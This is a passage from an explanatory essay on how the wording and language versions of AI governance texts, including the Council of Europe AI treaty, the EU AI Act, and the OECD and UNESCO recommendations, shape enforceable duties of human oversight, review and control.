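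Because the English and French texts of the Council of Europe's treaty have equal authority, a government can't dismiss *contrôle* in Article 8 as a loose translation, and a campaigner can't treat it as proof of a stronger duty that the English text understates. Correcting the French text took a decision by the Committee of Ministers, which a courtesy translation would not have needed. The cover of the Council of Europe's bilingual edition records the correction, made in April 2025, months after the treaty opened for signature.

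Article 33 applies only to treaties, but organisations can also give official status to several language versions of a non-binding text. The OECD's Recommendation is official only in English and French, so the French reference to a "final decision" was part of the official text in 2019.

EU law works similarly, with 24 official languages. In *CILFIT* (1982), the Court of Justice held that all language versions are equally authentic and that interpreting EU law involves comparing them. If they diverge, the Court looks at the purpose and general scheme of the rules.

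This helped an individual in a 1969 case before the Court about a scheme that sold cheap butter to people on social assistance. The German text required a coupon in the buyer's name, while the French and Italian texts required only an "individualised" one. A man in Ulm objected to revealing his name to the shopkeeper. The Court compared the versions and chose the least burdensome reading that still achieved the scheme's aim, so he didn't have to give his name.

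A court could treat the stop button the same way. Article 14 aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a closed hospital valve is clearly such a risk, so "safe state" is probably the better reading in every language version, including those that don't contain the phrase. The court could also cite *contrôle* against a provider that argued "oversight" meant only watching, though it would hardly need to, because every language version of the fourth paragraph requires the power to intervene.

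### The same words with different force

Drafters can copy a phrase from another text but change the clause around it. Article 26 of the AI Act and paragraph 103 of the treaty's explanatory report both use the phrase "the necessary competence, training and authority" for the people who oversee a system. The Act makes this something deployers "shall" ensure, and a company that ignores it can be fined, whereas the report is a non-binding commentary that qualifies the phrase with "where appropriate" and "should".

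The Act and the treaty use the same phrase, but only the Act gives a regulator something to enforce. If the welfare office had put an untrained temporary worker in charge of the AI system, it would have breached the Act. Under the treaty, the state could still argue that it protected claimants in some other way.

Copying is another reason a word may not reveal what its drafters feared. The treaty's drafters list seven legal and policy texts that they took into account and three political declarations that inspired parts of the negotiations. The ten include the OECD and UNESCO recommendations, the AI Act and the Bletchley Declaration. Drafters can adopt a phrase because it is familiar and other governments have already accepted it. The G20 took "human determination" from the OECD and still uses the phrase years after the OECD replaced it.

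A phrase adopted because it is familiar says little about the danger its new users had in mind.

### Changing one part at a time

UNESCO's clause on the staff member would give the claimant what he wants if the welfare office had to obey it. If the EU copied the clause into the AI Act with "shall" and a fine, the office would have to provide a staff member to review the decision or answer to the market surveillance authority. Without an enforceable duty, the claimant depends on the office's goodwill, however well the clause is written.

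Naming the actor matters almost as much, because the claimant then knows to ask for a staff member with the power to correct the decision. If the clause said only that "mechanisms for review should be in place", the office could send him to the ministry, which could send him to the software firm.

The condition that triggers a rule can make even a binding rule ineffective. If the new clause applied only to decisions that an AI system had "substantially informed", and the state decided what that meant, the office could argue that the official had made the decision. For a similar reason, the agent bought to order spare parts would escape most of the duties, although it could do as much damage as the agent bought to manage the pressure.

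The effect of changing the noun depends on which noun it is. Replacing "human oversight" with "human control" throughout Article 14 would change neither the list of abilities nor the engineer's powers. The French version already uses "contrôle humain". In a text with no such list, the change might matter a little more. An engineer who watches the water agent but can't stop it might satisfy a promise of "oversight", read loosely, but not one of "control", though neither promise would restore the water supply.

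Replacing a right to have someone "review and correct" a decision with a right to "human oversight" would take away a claimant's right to insist that a person reopen his file, because an official who watches the system in general would satisfy the new wording. Similarly, "determination" in UNESCO's rule on grave decisions requires a person to make the decision, not merely decline to object to it.

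The terms that matter most are therefore those that name something a person must do in a particular case, such as reviewing a refusal or making the final decision. "Oversight", "control" and "agency" describe a relationship between people and machines. A text that uses them must also list specific actions before anyone can tell whether a duty-bearer has complied, and one that uses "human-centric" must specify even more.

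Negotiators removed a useful term from both the OECD and Council of Europe texts, "determination" from the first and "human review" from the second. Both texts now use "oversight", which a government can more easily claim to have provided.
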